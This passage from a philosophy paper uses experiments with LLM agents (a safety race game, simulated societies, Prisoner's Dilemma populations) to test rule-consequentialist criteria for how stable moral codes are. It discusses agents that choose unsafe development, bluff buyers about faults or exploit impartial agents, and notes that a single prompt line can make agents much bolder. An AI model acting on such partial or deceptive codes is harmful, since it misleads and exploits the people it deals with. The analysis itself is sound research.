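A partial code might also spread because people react to what a rival does, before anyone knows whether it works. Fernández Domingos and Han studied such reactions in an AI race experiment. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person ran a company in a technology race. In every round, safe development moved the company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more points. The race lasted at least five rounds, and every round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

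The danger of unsafe development fell only on the winner, or on both companies after a tie. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which it had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Races last nine rounds on average, so the rules imply these expected points per company:

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe |
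|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the two higher risks, both companies do far better if both are always safe. But a strategy of always being safe can be invaded by one that is unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, a company that is unsafe once wins the whole prize from an always-safe rival and can expect 99 points, even at the highest risk. A company that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move is much harder to exploit, because it draws level one round later.

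People often chose the unsafe option, and the level of risk made little difference. After the first round, they chose it 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, and 58.4% of the time overall. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two hypotheses, that people would choose the safe option more often at 90% than at 60% and that their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would predict their choices. The results supported neither hypothesis. They added the 10% group only after seeing the first results.

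The findings on rivalry come from exploratory analyses. The rival's last move mattered most. In a regression that also included the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was only just significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in a version that left out the player's first choice (p = 0.11). In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to be unsafe, perhaps because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

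Each pair ran one race and nobody saw how other pairs had done, so participants could not copy successful players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) calculated from the same data that winners had chosen the unsafe option 16 percentage points more often than losers. This suggests that a company that copied race winners and overlooked their setbacks would have become less safe.

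To study imitation, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which four rules compete: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. When players respond strongly to differences in payoffs, the always-unsafe rule is most common at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that starts unsafe at 60%, and the copier that starts safe at 90%. Two copiers that both start unsafe keep choosing unsafe, so at a maximum risk of 60% selection leads to a population that earns about 27 points each, when 59 were available.

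The people in the experiment did not behave like that population. The version of the model that fits them best has much weaker selection. In it, a player who compares himself with someone 50 points ahead copies that person 62% of the time, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. At the strong setting, he would do so almost every time.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play this race game and compared their play with the evolutionary model at its strong setting. The last column of the table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, when the instructions described the game as a technology race.

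| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices in the evolutionary model | People | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.2% | 64.0% | 0% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 55.8% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 56.4% | 0% |

The zeros are not good evidence of restraint. When Pham and colleagues first tested the model's understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff only 17% of the time. Under other cover stories with the same rules, its rate of unsafe choices rose to as much as a third. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the cover story made a difference only when P meant safe.

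Seven newer models gave very different results. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 56% for people. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People differed from each other much more than runs of the same model did.

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly all its decisions at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its average of 33% suggests that it was mostly safe at the middle level too. Given the payoffs above, this is close to the best rule for both companies at each level of risk. At the middle level, it is the opposite of what the evolutionary model predicts. But the models played against copies of themselves. As in Skyrms's case of perfect correlation, a code that does well against its own copies can win under those conditions, even if it could not hold out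 against an agent that opened with an unsafe move.

A single sentence in the instructions could outweigh these differences. Pham and colleagues gave some agents a description of their company's leader, on a six-step scale from cautious to bold. Going from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. More partial newcomers are therefore very easy to introduce into a competition between codes, since any business that can add a line to its agent's instructions can produce one.

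### A simulated society of hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, studied which moral outlooks survive in a richer social setting than a race or a Prisoner's Dilemma, one where agents can remember, talk, hunt together, share food, rob and kill. They placed eight agents, all run by GPT-5-mini, in a simulated prehistoric society, with two agents of each of four moral types. Universal agents cared about everybody, reciprocal agents about those who cared in return, kin-focused agents about their families, and selfish agents about themselves. A type counted as surviving a run if any of its members were alive after 80 steps.

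| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the universal and reciprocal types had the most stable results across settings. The table supports this more strongly for the universal type, which survived in at least half of the runs in every setting. The reciprocal type survived in only two of the eight runs with plenty of food, no more than the selfish type. Each of the other settings had four runs, so a difference between two and three survivals means very little.

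In the first setting the kin-focused agents did best by accepting the universal agents' help and spending the surplus on their own children, so a clannish code again exploited a more generous one. Baseline runs with two other models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, also favoured the kin-focused agents. But hiding the types helped the universal agents, which seems to contradict the theorem that hidden codes allow little impartiality. This is probably because eight agents who live together learn each other's habits even when their types are hidden. Nobody could misread the universal agents' behaviour, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative neighbour for a selfish one and lost a partner.

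The selfish type failed partly because of the experiment's rules. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues defined selfish agents as giving their children none. Some selfish agents also killed each other when food was scarce.

Children inherit their parents' type without mutation. Each type starts as a quarter of the population and can't return once it dies out. The study therefore tests which types survive together when they start in equal numbers. It can't show whether a society of universal agents would resist the arrival of a single selfish or kin-focused agent, though the success of the kin-focused agents when food was plentiful gives some reason to doubt that it would.

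### Many models under selection

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested whether newer language models still lean towards cooperation when strategies compete. For each of three prompt styles, four models each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Populations of 12 agents then evolved until one attitude had taken over, 500 times for each combination of model and prompt. When populations started with four agents of each attitude, cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations. Aggression won 2% to 27% of the time.

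He also started populations with eight aggressive agents out of 12. If payoffs made no difference, aggression would win two thirds of the time by chance. It won less often in all twelve combinations, and only 12% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the plainest prompt. When the simulation included errors that reversed a tenth of all moves, aggression won between 52% and 77% of the time.

Here the cooperative agents are the newcomers, which is close to the reverse of the test that matters for an impartial code. But Zúñiga Bolívar's payoff tables also allow the test with aggressive newcomers. In all twelve combinations, an aggressive agent among cooperative ones gets less (1.08 to 2.82) than the cooperative ones get from each other (2.57 to 3.00). So the cooperative strategies meet Maynard Smith's first condition against the aggressive ones, at least when nobody makes mistakes. In nine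 combinations they also do better than aggressive agents at every mix of the two. In the other three, aggressive agents do better only once they make up more than about 72%, 77% or 98% of the population.

The matches lasted 1,000 rounds, though, which strongly favors reciprocity. The cooperative strategies were also not impartial towards everyone. Those that GPT-5.4 Mini wrote under the plainest prompt always cooperated with each other but cooperated with aggressive strategies less than 3% of the time. The code that passes the test is therefore a reciprocal one between partners who meet repeatedly, which is a different situation from two agents meeting once over a used car.

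The results are much worse in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people whose assistants each ran on one of three models and had either "Collective" or "Selfish" instructions. The assistants played three games in groups of 4 or 64: contributing to a public good, averting a shared disaster and harvesting a common resource. They saw how many others had cooperated but not who. After each generation, users could copy the model and instructions of a randomly chosen person, and were more likely to do so if that person had done better. A small mutation rate reintroduced combinations that had disappeared.

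After 2,000 generations, the populations looked like this. Welfare runs from 0%, the worst possible total, to 100%, the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because a few groups of four will consist entirely of Collective users by chance and do very well. Contributors to the public goods game also get more of their contribution back in small groups. Everybody shares equally in twice the total contributed, so a contribution of 1 returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

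Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent tension between his results and theirs, and leaves open whether the method of selection or the size of the population explains it. The difference between the games seems a more likely explanation. In a match between two players, each can respond directly to the other's aggression, but in an anonymous group of 64, nobody can single out a free rider, and withholding a contribution hurts everybody. A market in which agents deal in pairs but can't trace a bad deal to the agent that caused it would fall somewhere between these two cases.

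Users copied models and instructions together, so the study can't fully separate a code's success from that of the model running it. Users running GPT-5.4 Mini with Selfish instructions made up 65% of the large public goods groups and 80% of the large disaster groups, perhaps partly because that model wrote better strategies.

### The missing test

Consistent with the theory, cooperative codes do well across the experiments when two agents interact for a long time and can respond to each other's actions, and badly in large anonymous groups. Ao and Wu's model predicts that a commitment also does badly when it binds one side and the other can exploit it. But none of these populations began with nearly everybody under one good code and a few agents under a more partial one. Zhou and colleagues started four types at equal strength, Zúñiga Bolívar used either equal numbers or an aggressive majority,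 and the users in Willis and colleagues' simulation also started out mixed.

The starting mix matters because a code can lose from a mixed start and still resist invasion once established. For example, the frank code in the Stag Hunt version of the car sale would die out from an even start despite its invasion barrier of one quarter, and an experimenter might conclude that frankness can't survive competition. The large groups in the study by Willis and colleagues may have ended up selfish because a Collective population has no invasion barrier, or because it has one but the simulation never started with enough Collective agents for it to hold.

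The method for a better test already exists. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) calculates the chance that a single newcomer takes over a population of 100 that follows a different rule. But it does this only for four standard rules in the repeated game, not for the language models themselves.

A direct test would start with 95 agents under an impartial code and five under a slightly more partial one, all running on the same model so that only the code differs. They would bargain over one-off sales in which the seller's agent knows about a fault. After each round, some agents would switch to the code of an agent that had done better. If the codes earned the same, the partial code would spread to all 100 agents by chance in about 5% of runs, and 500 runs would be enough to estimate that rate to within about a percentage point. Repeating the test with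 10, 20 and 40 agents starting under the partial code would show whether there is an invasion barrier and roughly where it lies.

The newcomers should differ only a little from the established agents. The existing studies pit cooperative agents against ones told to be selfish, aggressive or deceptive, but a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to release an agent that is honest about a car's engine and vague about its gearbox. Some buyers should have no agent. In all of these studies, partial conduct harms other players, who can respond in some way. A buyer who bargains in person and never comes back can't, and nobody has yet measured how quickly more partial codes replace those that protect such buyers.

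## What rule consequentialism's acceptance tests can detect

In an experiment on competing codes, the share of people who follow each code can change over time, but rule consequentialists usually hold these shares fixed. They assume that a certain proportion of people accept a code, estimate how well everyone would then do, and compare the result with that of other codes. They have argued for two decades about which proportion to assume. Under most of their proposals, a code scores the same whether or not it is about to lose its followers.

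### Hooker's principle

Most of this debate concerns the version of rule consequentialism that Hooker set out in his 2000 book *Ideal Code, Real World*. Driver (2002), in a review with the same title, quotes his principle in full. An act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one "whose internalization by the overwhelming majority of everyone everywhere" in each new generation has the greatest expected value, which is the sum of each possible result's value multiplied by its probability. Value means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. The calculation includes "all costs of getting the code internalized". If several codes tie, the one closest to conventional morality wins.

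People who have internalised a code are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it, resent others who break it and believe that all this is justified. As Smith points out in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, they may still give in to temptation, so fewer people may comply with a code than accept it.

Hooker takes "overwhelming majority" to mean 90%. Earlier rule utilitarians assumed that everybody would comply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that fails. If everybody kept the rules against assault and theft, nobody would need rules about punishment. Since every rule takes effort to teach, the best code for such a world would contain no rules about punishment, and it would be a poor guide in a world where some people break the rules. This is one form of what Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, calls the ideal world objection.

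Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that the 90% figure is a compromise. It is close enough to 100% to keep the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but far enough below it "to make salient the problems about partial compliance". They concede that "approximately 90%" would have been better, and say that choosing a single rate does little harm if the resulting rules have no implausible implications.

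Some rules in Hooker's code hold whatever other people do, such as the ban on killing the innocent. The code also requires people to do good for others and to prevent disasters, until the total sacrifice over their lifetime becomes significant. But to discourage free riding, it does not require people to be kind, or to hold back to their own disadvantage, when the others involved "refuse to do the same". Hooker's code is therefore partly reciprocal, and an agent that followed it would not have to keep making concessions to a partial agent that never made any.

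Parfit's last version of the theory had a narrower exception. According to Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (2020), Parfit thought the best rules would tell people not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". In the two-code example, an agent that is impartial towards a partial one loses 1 for its own side but gives the other side 3. That does some good, so the exception would not apply, and the impartial agent would have to go on being exploited.

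### The same 2.8 for a code that lasts and a code that collapses

When 90% of agents in the two-code example accept the impartial code and the rest accept the partial one, the average payoff is 2.8. With the proportions reversed, it is 1.2. The impartial code is therefore better by 1.6 per agent in each meeting, and it passes Hooker's test unless the added burden of teaching it is at least that large. But at 90% acceptance, agents that accept the impartial code average 2.7, while those that reject it average 3.7. If developers copy the more successful code and agents meet at random, acceptance will fall below 90%, and the average payoff will fall too.

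Hooker's test does not register this, because the average is the same when the code is perfectly safe. Let r again be the added chance of meeting one's own kind, and keep the acceptance rate at 90%:

| r | Payoff to impartial agents | Payoff to partial agents | Average payoff | What happens to the impartial code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 3.70 | 2.80 | It declines |
| 1/3 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 2.80 | Its share stays the same |
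| 0.5 | 2.85 | 2.35 | 2.80 | It spreads |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 | It spreads |

An impartial act adds 2 to the total whoever the partner is, so the total depends only on how many agents are impartial, but whether the code survives depends on who receives the benefits. Tobia comes close to this point in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* when he says that it may matter *which* 90% of people accept a code, since a dense pocket of dissenters could have very different effects from the same number spread evenly. In this model, the distribution of dissenters doesn't change the average payoff, but it determines whether the code survives.

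Testing at a fixed acceptance rate can even count against the rule that protects a code. Suppose agents can recognise partial partners and, as Hooker's exception allows, are partial towards them in return. At 90% acceptance, followers of this reciprocal code get 2.8 and partial agents get 1, so the code would hold out against them. But reciprocity lowers the average payoff to 2.62, because each meeting between a follower and a partial agent produces a total of 2 instead of 4. If the other 10% are partial whatever happens, nothing offsets this loss.

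A good reply on Hooker's behalf is that someone who rejects a code may still comply with it because they benefit from complying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts incentives and deterrence among the consequences of accepting a code, and says that Richard Brandt and Harsanyi gave incentive effects a large role in developing the theory. If partial developers found that others treated their agents decently only when those agents behaved decently, they might have their agents behave impartially without believing in the code. Then 90% of agents would accept the reciprocal code, all of them would comply with it, and the average would be 3. On this reading, Hooker's test does take account of how a code changes the behaviour of those who reject it, but it still assumes that they remain 10% of the population.

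Smith raises a further problem for reciprocal rules. Three factories share a river that stays healthy if at most one of them dumps waste in it. Suppose the code tells each owner to pay for cleaner disposal if exactly one of the others is dumping, and otherwise to dump. All three owners obey the code if they all dump, which ruins the river, but they also all obey it if only one dumps, which leaves the river healthy. So full acceptance of this code has no definite value. The same is true of a rule to be impartial only towards those who are impartial to you, because everyone complies with it fully whether all are partial or all are impartial. Tit-for-tat avoids this problem by fixing the first move.

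### Ridge's average over every rate

Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that something as important as morality should not rest on an arbitrary acceptance rate like 90%. On his variable-rate theory, the best code is the one with the highest expected value averaged over all acceptance rates from 0% to 100%.

For the impartial code in the two-code example, that average is 2. For the partial code, it depends on what people who reject the code do instead. If they become impartial, the partial code also averages 2, because the calculation covers the same mixtures of agents in reverse order. The two codes then tie, and the one that is easier to teach wins. If people who reject a code always look after their own side, the partial code scores 1 at every acceptance rate and loses.

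People can reject a code in countless ways, and nobody has a principled way to choose among them. Smith thinks this problem is fatal to every version of the theory that assumes less than full acceptance. She constructs a case in which one code is better if the rejecters follow their self-interest and another is better if they follow the prevailing morality. Evolutionary models don't have quite this problem because they specify the rival code, but their results then hold only for that rival.

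Ridge's method averages over all acceptance rates, so a code scores lower if it works badly when few people follow it. But the average gives every rate the same weight, however likely it is, as Tobia objects in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, so it doesn't measure whether acceptance is likely to decline. In the Stag Hunt version of the car sale, if those who reject the frank code are guarded, it averages 2.83 against 3 for the guarded code, so Ridge's method rejects it. Yet the frank code recovers whenever less than a quarter of agents defect, and it loses because of acceptance rates that it would probably never reach. The opposite error occurs in the two-code example, where the impartial code beats the partial one by 2 to 1 and then dies out.

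The average can also mislead in the other direction. Hooker and Fletcher compare a code worth 100 at every acceptance rate with one worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at 50% and 1% acceptance. The second code averages 101 over these three rates, so it ranks higher even if full acceptance is impossible.

Ridge expects the best code to contain different rules for societies in which nearly everyone, most people or almost nobody accepts it, so its followers would know what to do as their numbers fell. But such rules could speed up the decline. If the code required agents to be impartial only while most others were, they would all stop as soon as partial agents made up half the population.

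Ridge also gives an example of a rule that could slow a decline. If 90% of people accept good rules, trying to convert the rest seems arrogant, but if only 60% do, it may be a duty. He thinks that a code chosen for 90% acceptance would wrongly forbid it even then. Hooker and Fletcher answer that the general duty to do good already requires it, provided that it would help others more than anything else you could do and would not demand too great a sacrifice. So Hooker's code can require its followers to defend it. This would be hard in the two-code example, because a partial developer can accept all their arguments and still do better by staying partial.

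### Smith's best rate

Smith imagines a generation choosing a moral code to teach its children. The generation could affect how many of them accept the code, because harsher teaching might win more followers but would reduce welfare. Each code therefore has an acceptance profile, which gives its expected value at each rate of acceptance. Winning over the last few people usually does more harm than good. Smith's optimum-rate theory selects the code whose profile reaches the highest expected value, and the teachers then aim for the rate that produces it.

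Suppose that getting a share p of agents to accept the impartial code lowers value by 1.25p² per agent. The net value is then 1 + 2p − 1.25p², which is 1.75 at full acceptance, 1.79 at 90% and 1.80 at its peak of 80%, so the teachers should stop at 80%. But at that rate a partial agent still does better than an impartial one by 1, so the share will not stay there without further effort. Tobia objects that a code with an excellent but improbable peak is not obviously the best. A code that reaches its peak but does not stay there has a similar defect.

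### Weighting each rate by its likelihood

Tobia's own proposal is the maximising-expectation rate. For each acceptance level, you multiply the expected value of the code at that level by the probability that society will accept it at that level, and then add up the results:

∑ p(lₙ) E[uₙ], for n from 0 to 100.

He writes that the case for this method rests partly on "allowance for change", but he does not say when to measure the acceptance level. It could be the level a society reaches when it first adopts the code. If we were sure this would be 90%, the impartial code would score 2.8, as on Hooker's test. If the probabilities instead cover the whole period in which the code has any effect, the method does detect drift.

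Suppose the impartial code starts at 90% in the two-code example and developers copy successful codes. Its average payoff is 2.68 over the first unit of time, 1.46 over the first ten and 1.05 over the first hundred. If each agent has one meeting per unit of time, the code produces a total gain of 4.6 per agent over universal partiality before it disappears. So a code that will not last can still be worth adopting, as long as teaching it lowers total payoff by less than 4.6 per agent. Under Hooker's fixed acceptance rate, the gain would be 1.8 per unit of time forever.

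The table compares the tests on both versions of the car sale. It leaves out teaching costs and assumes that those who reject a code are partial in the first version and guarded in the second. It also includes the "top rate" of 100%, which Teemu Toppinen defended in 2016.

| Test | Impartial code (the partial code scores 1) | Frank code (the guarded code scores 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Top rate | 3.00 | 4.00 |
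| Fixed rate of 90% | 2.80 | 3.54 |
| Variable rate | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Optimum rate | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Expectation over the long run, starting from 90% | Falls towards 1 | Rises towards 4 |

Only the last row shows that the impartial code collapses while the frank code recovers. That row depends on a forecast of how acceptance will change. Tobia answers a general worry about demanding too much knowledge by saying that expected values are designed for uncertainty and that people can update them as they learn more. That is fair, but the forecast for a code depends on which rivals appear and how developers respond to them, and the experiments so far provide little evidence about either.

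### Assumptions about teaching, enforcement and the future

Timothy Miller tried to avoid choosing an acceptance rate. According to Tobia, Miller's *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem* (2015) proposes evaluating an "expanded code", meaning a code together with stipulated methods of teaching and enforcing it. You then work out how many people would accept the code under those methods.

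Tobia replies that this only moves the difficulty, because no method guarantees a particular acceptance rate, and a society that tries to use one method may end up using another. In his example of four codes and four methods, the second code has the highest value, 10, under the third method. But if the society aims for the first method and has only a one-in-ten chance of ending up with the third, his probabilities give the second code an expected value of 2.8 and the third code 6.4. An impartial code backed by strict inspections could be like the second code, with excellent results if the inspections happen but poor results in the more likely case that they don't.

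He concludes that the dispute over acceptance rates is one case of a wider problem, because rule consequentialists must make assumptions about who will accept and obey a code, how people will teach and enforce it, and how closely the future will resemble the present. He finds it plausible to weight the possibilities by their probability in each case.

This diagnosis is right, but it needs an addition to cover invasion. Conditions in Tobia's uncertain future may differ from ours, as they might after a change in climate or technology. A partial code spreads because of interactions within the market, where impartial agents give partial ones a payoff of 4. The probability of each future therefore depends on the code that people adopt. Tobia's method allows this dependence to be included but doesn't require it.

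Tim Mulgan's version of rule consequentialism comes closer to including a code's stability. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, explains that Mulgan ranks moral outlooks by the expected value of the consequences of trying to teach them to the next generation. He considers many possible futures, including "broken" ones in which water and food have become scarce. He does not fix an acceptance rate. If pupils would soon abandon a code, that is one of the consequences of trying to teach it. Miller (2021), in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, argues that some claimed advantages of judging codes by their acceptance really favour judging them by the results of teaching.

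Even this version assumes that a whole generation teaches one code. When several developers train agents, each decides what to teach its own, so the drift toward more partial codes begins with the developers. Anyone who calculates the results of all developers teaching the impartial code to every new model is assuming that none of them will switch.

### The cost of keeping a code in place

A defender of Hooker could say that his principle already accounts for drift by including the costs of internalisation. Whether it does depends on what those costs include.

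Two texts support a narrow reading. Hooker's 2020 chapter defines teaching and internalisation costs as the costs to those who teach the rules and those who learn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the calculation should start from children who have not yet learned any moral code. Otherwise the difficulty of persuading sexists to give up their views would count against a proposal for equal treatment of women, and an unjustified code would influence the choice of its replacement. Someone could similarly argue that the attractions of a more partial code should not count against an impartial one.

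The wide reading also has support. Smith reports that Hooker says later in his book that the costs of maintaining and reinforcing the code must count too. The phrase "in each new generation" also supports this reading. Hooker and Fletcher say that the costs recur because each generation of infants is born about as selfish as the last. If 90% of each generation must accept the code, however much effort that takes, then a code that tends to lose followers has high costs.

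The wide reading seems better. The argument about sexism excludes the cost of removing beliefs that people already happen to hold, which would differ from one society to another. In the two-code example, the temptation to be partial comes from the payoffs, not from anyone's earlier moral education. It would arise again in any market with those payoffs, much as selfishness recurs in each generation of infants.

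For software, upkeep may be nearly the whole cost. Sauchelli doubts that teaching costs rule out demanding codes even for people, and gives the example of novice Buddhists, who learn an impersonal ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self. Training an agent to be honest with the other side is probably easier still. Paying its developer to leave it that way may not be. (Hooker and Fletcher exclude future generations whose natures technology has changed, so it is unclear how far "each new generation" could apply to agents that their developers design.)

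Suppose a marketplace fines partial agents 1 per meeting. If 90% of agents accept the impartial code and meetings are random, impartial and partial agents both get 2.7 on average, and a slightly larger fine would make the impartial code spread. If the money from the fines benefits nobody, the average payoff is 1.7 higher than under universal partiality. The marketplace could therefore spend up to 1.7 per agent per meeting on catching offenders before universal partiality gave a higher average payoff.

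Counting these costs can also change which code is best. Suppose the impartial code produces 2.7 per agent and costs 0.4 to police, leaving 2.3. Under a slightly more partial code, agents must answer questions about faults truthfully but need not disclose faults unasked. This code might produce only 2.6 but cost 0.1 to police, because buyers could check the answers themselves. It would leave 2.5 and so be the better code. On the narrow reading, the impartial code would be better, by 2.7 to 2.6.

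On either reading, the acceptance rate is an assumption. The wide reading counts the burden of keeping it at 90%, but the calculation gives the same result whether or not anyone is willing to take on that burden. In a market with an inspector, the impartial code is worth 2.3 per meeting for as long as the inspector stays. In a market without one, it is worth 2.8 at the start but barely more than the partial code by the end.

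## Should a code have to be stable as well as optimal?

If developers copy their more successful rivals, the impartial code declines until it does hardly better than the partial one. A rule consequentialist could treat this decline as a defect in the code, or as a misfortune with no bearing on whether the code is justified. The argument for calling it a defect has four steps:

1. We should judge a code by what follows from adopting it.
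2. What follows from adopting a code includes whatever people later replace it with.
3. When developers copy success, a more partial code replaces an unstable one.
4. So the code that would be best if everybody kept it may not be the best one to adopt.

This conclusion is weaker than the stability requirement, under which a code is justified only if it would persist once adopted. A short-lived code can still be worth adopting, but the conclusion does mean that a test like Hooker's can pick the wrong code.

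### Is acceptance a test or a forecast?

A defender of such tests could reply that we imagine general acceptance of a code to find out which acts are wrong, not to predict whether people will go on accepting it. That is a problem for those who teach the code. If bluffing agents drive honest ones out of the market, the honest agents have lost their business, but lying about a gearbox is as wrong as it was before. Some philosophers are comfortable with this result. According to the political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018), in *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order*, David Estlund embraces the conclusion that a political theory may have "no practical value at all".

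Rule consequentialists can't easily follow Estlund, because they recommend codes for the good those codes do. Tobia points out that a code might seem ideal yet win no followers, and that no plausible theory concerned with consequences could endorse such a code. A code that 90% of people accept for a month and then drop is not much better. Anyone who agrees with Tobia is already judging codes partly by a prediction of how many people would adopt them, and needs a reason to leave out how many would keep them.

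A code nobody can learn is useless as a guide, whereas developers can keep the impartial code but choose not to. That may be a reason to count unlearnability against a code but not instability. However, Hooker's 90% acceptance rate already allows for people who could accept the code and don't. If their refusal counts at the start, it is hard to see why it shouldn't count later.

Judging a code by everything that follows from its adoption has a different weakness. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *Objections to Rule Consequentialism* (2022), imagines an evil demon who will torture us all unless we come to approve of torturing puppies. Approval alone satisfies the demon, so a code that permits torturing puppies is good to accept, even though nobody has any reason to torture one. Giving a code credit for lasting could raise the same problem if it lasts because of a rule that does no good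 when people act on it.

This worry is smaller for the rules that protect codes in practice, because the protection comes from what agents do. An agent that refuses to deal with a bluffer makes bluffing less profitable. If the agent only approved of refusing, but still dealt with the bluffer, the bluffer would lose nothing.

### Changing the payoffs

The step about imitation holds only while the payoffs stay the same. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) grants that just arrangements may not be in equilibrium, because acting fairly is not generally a person's best reply when others act fairly. He describes two kinds of instability. People may want to profit from others' restraint, or they may break the rules to protect themselves because they expect others to break them.

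In the two-code example, an agent gains from partiality both by exploiting impartial agents and by protecting itself against partial ones. In the Stag Hunt version of the car sale, only the need for protection threatens the frank code, because an agent that trusts the other side does best by being frank. Published audits that reassured everybody would therefore be enough to preserve the frank code, but not the impartial code, because agents would still gain by exploiting impartial ones.

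Rawls compares Hobbes's sovereign to a mechanism added to a scheme of cooperation that would be unstable without it, and thinks that a shared sense of justice can also make the scheme stable. Binmore has less faith in appeals to morality, and says that simply telling people to be more trusting or honest is a waste of time. But he thinks we can find out when honesty makes sense and try to create more of those situations. For AI agents, this might mean a law against undisclosed faults, a reputation system, or a marketplace that tests the agents it admits.

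Suppose impartial agents start at 99% of the population and decline until a law fines partial agents 1.5 per meeting. Impartial agents then do better by 0.5, and their code spreads again. The later the law takes effect, the longer the recovery takes. If it takes effect at time 3, 83% of agents are still impartial, and their share returns to 99% in 6 units of time. If it takes effect at time 9.2, only 1% are still impartial, and the recovery takes more than 18 units. A code that cannot last by itself may therefore be worth adopting to keep honest dealing common until such a law takes effect.

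An unstable code does not have to collapse if a law supports it, but we are then judging the code together with the law and its burdens. Where nobody will provide such a law, instability still leads to collapse.

The step also leaves open how much worse the replacement is, and a small move towards partiality could bring a large loss. Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, argues that when many rules interact, two nearly identical sets of rules can differ enormously in value, so a reformer who gets one detail wrong may end up with a terrible arrangement instead of an attractive one. For example, letting agents keep quiet about faults until somebody asks would do little harm if buyers knew what to ask, but a great deal if they didn't.

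### Three ways for stability to count

To see what difference stability could make, we can compare the impartial code with a stable one. Suppose an agent can carry a certificate proving that it deals honestly with other certified agents, and that carrying it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per meeting. Certified agents are impartial with each other and partial towards everyone else.

| | The other is certified | The other is partial | The other is impartial, with no certificate |
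|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a certified agent** | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| **Payoff to the other agent** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Certified agents get 2 from each other. A lone partial agent among them gets 1 and a lone impartial agent gets 0, so neither can invade. In a mixture of certified and partial agents, the certified do better whenever they make up more than half, so the certified code has an invasion barrier of one half against the partial code. But when everyone follows the certified code, each agent gets a third less than under universal impartiality.

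Stability could matter in at least three ways. It could be a requirement, so that a code that would not persist is not justified, however good it would be if it did. Instability could instead lower a code's expected value by the good that is lost when people abandon it. Or stability could affect only which code we should promote, while the code that would be best if everybody accepted it still determines what is right.

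| How stability counts | The code that determines what is right | The code to promote |
|---|---|---|
| As a veto | Certified | Certified |
| As a cost | Whichever produces more over time | The same one |
| For promotion only | Impartial | Certified, unless somebody can change the payoffs |

These differences affect how we judge particular acts. Suppose a certified agent bluffs an honest agent that has no certificate. If instability rules a code out, the bluffer is following the justified code. If stability matters only for deciding which code to promote, the bluffer does wrong, though its developer may have had good reason to build it that way.

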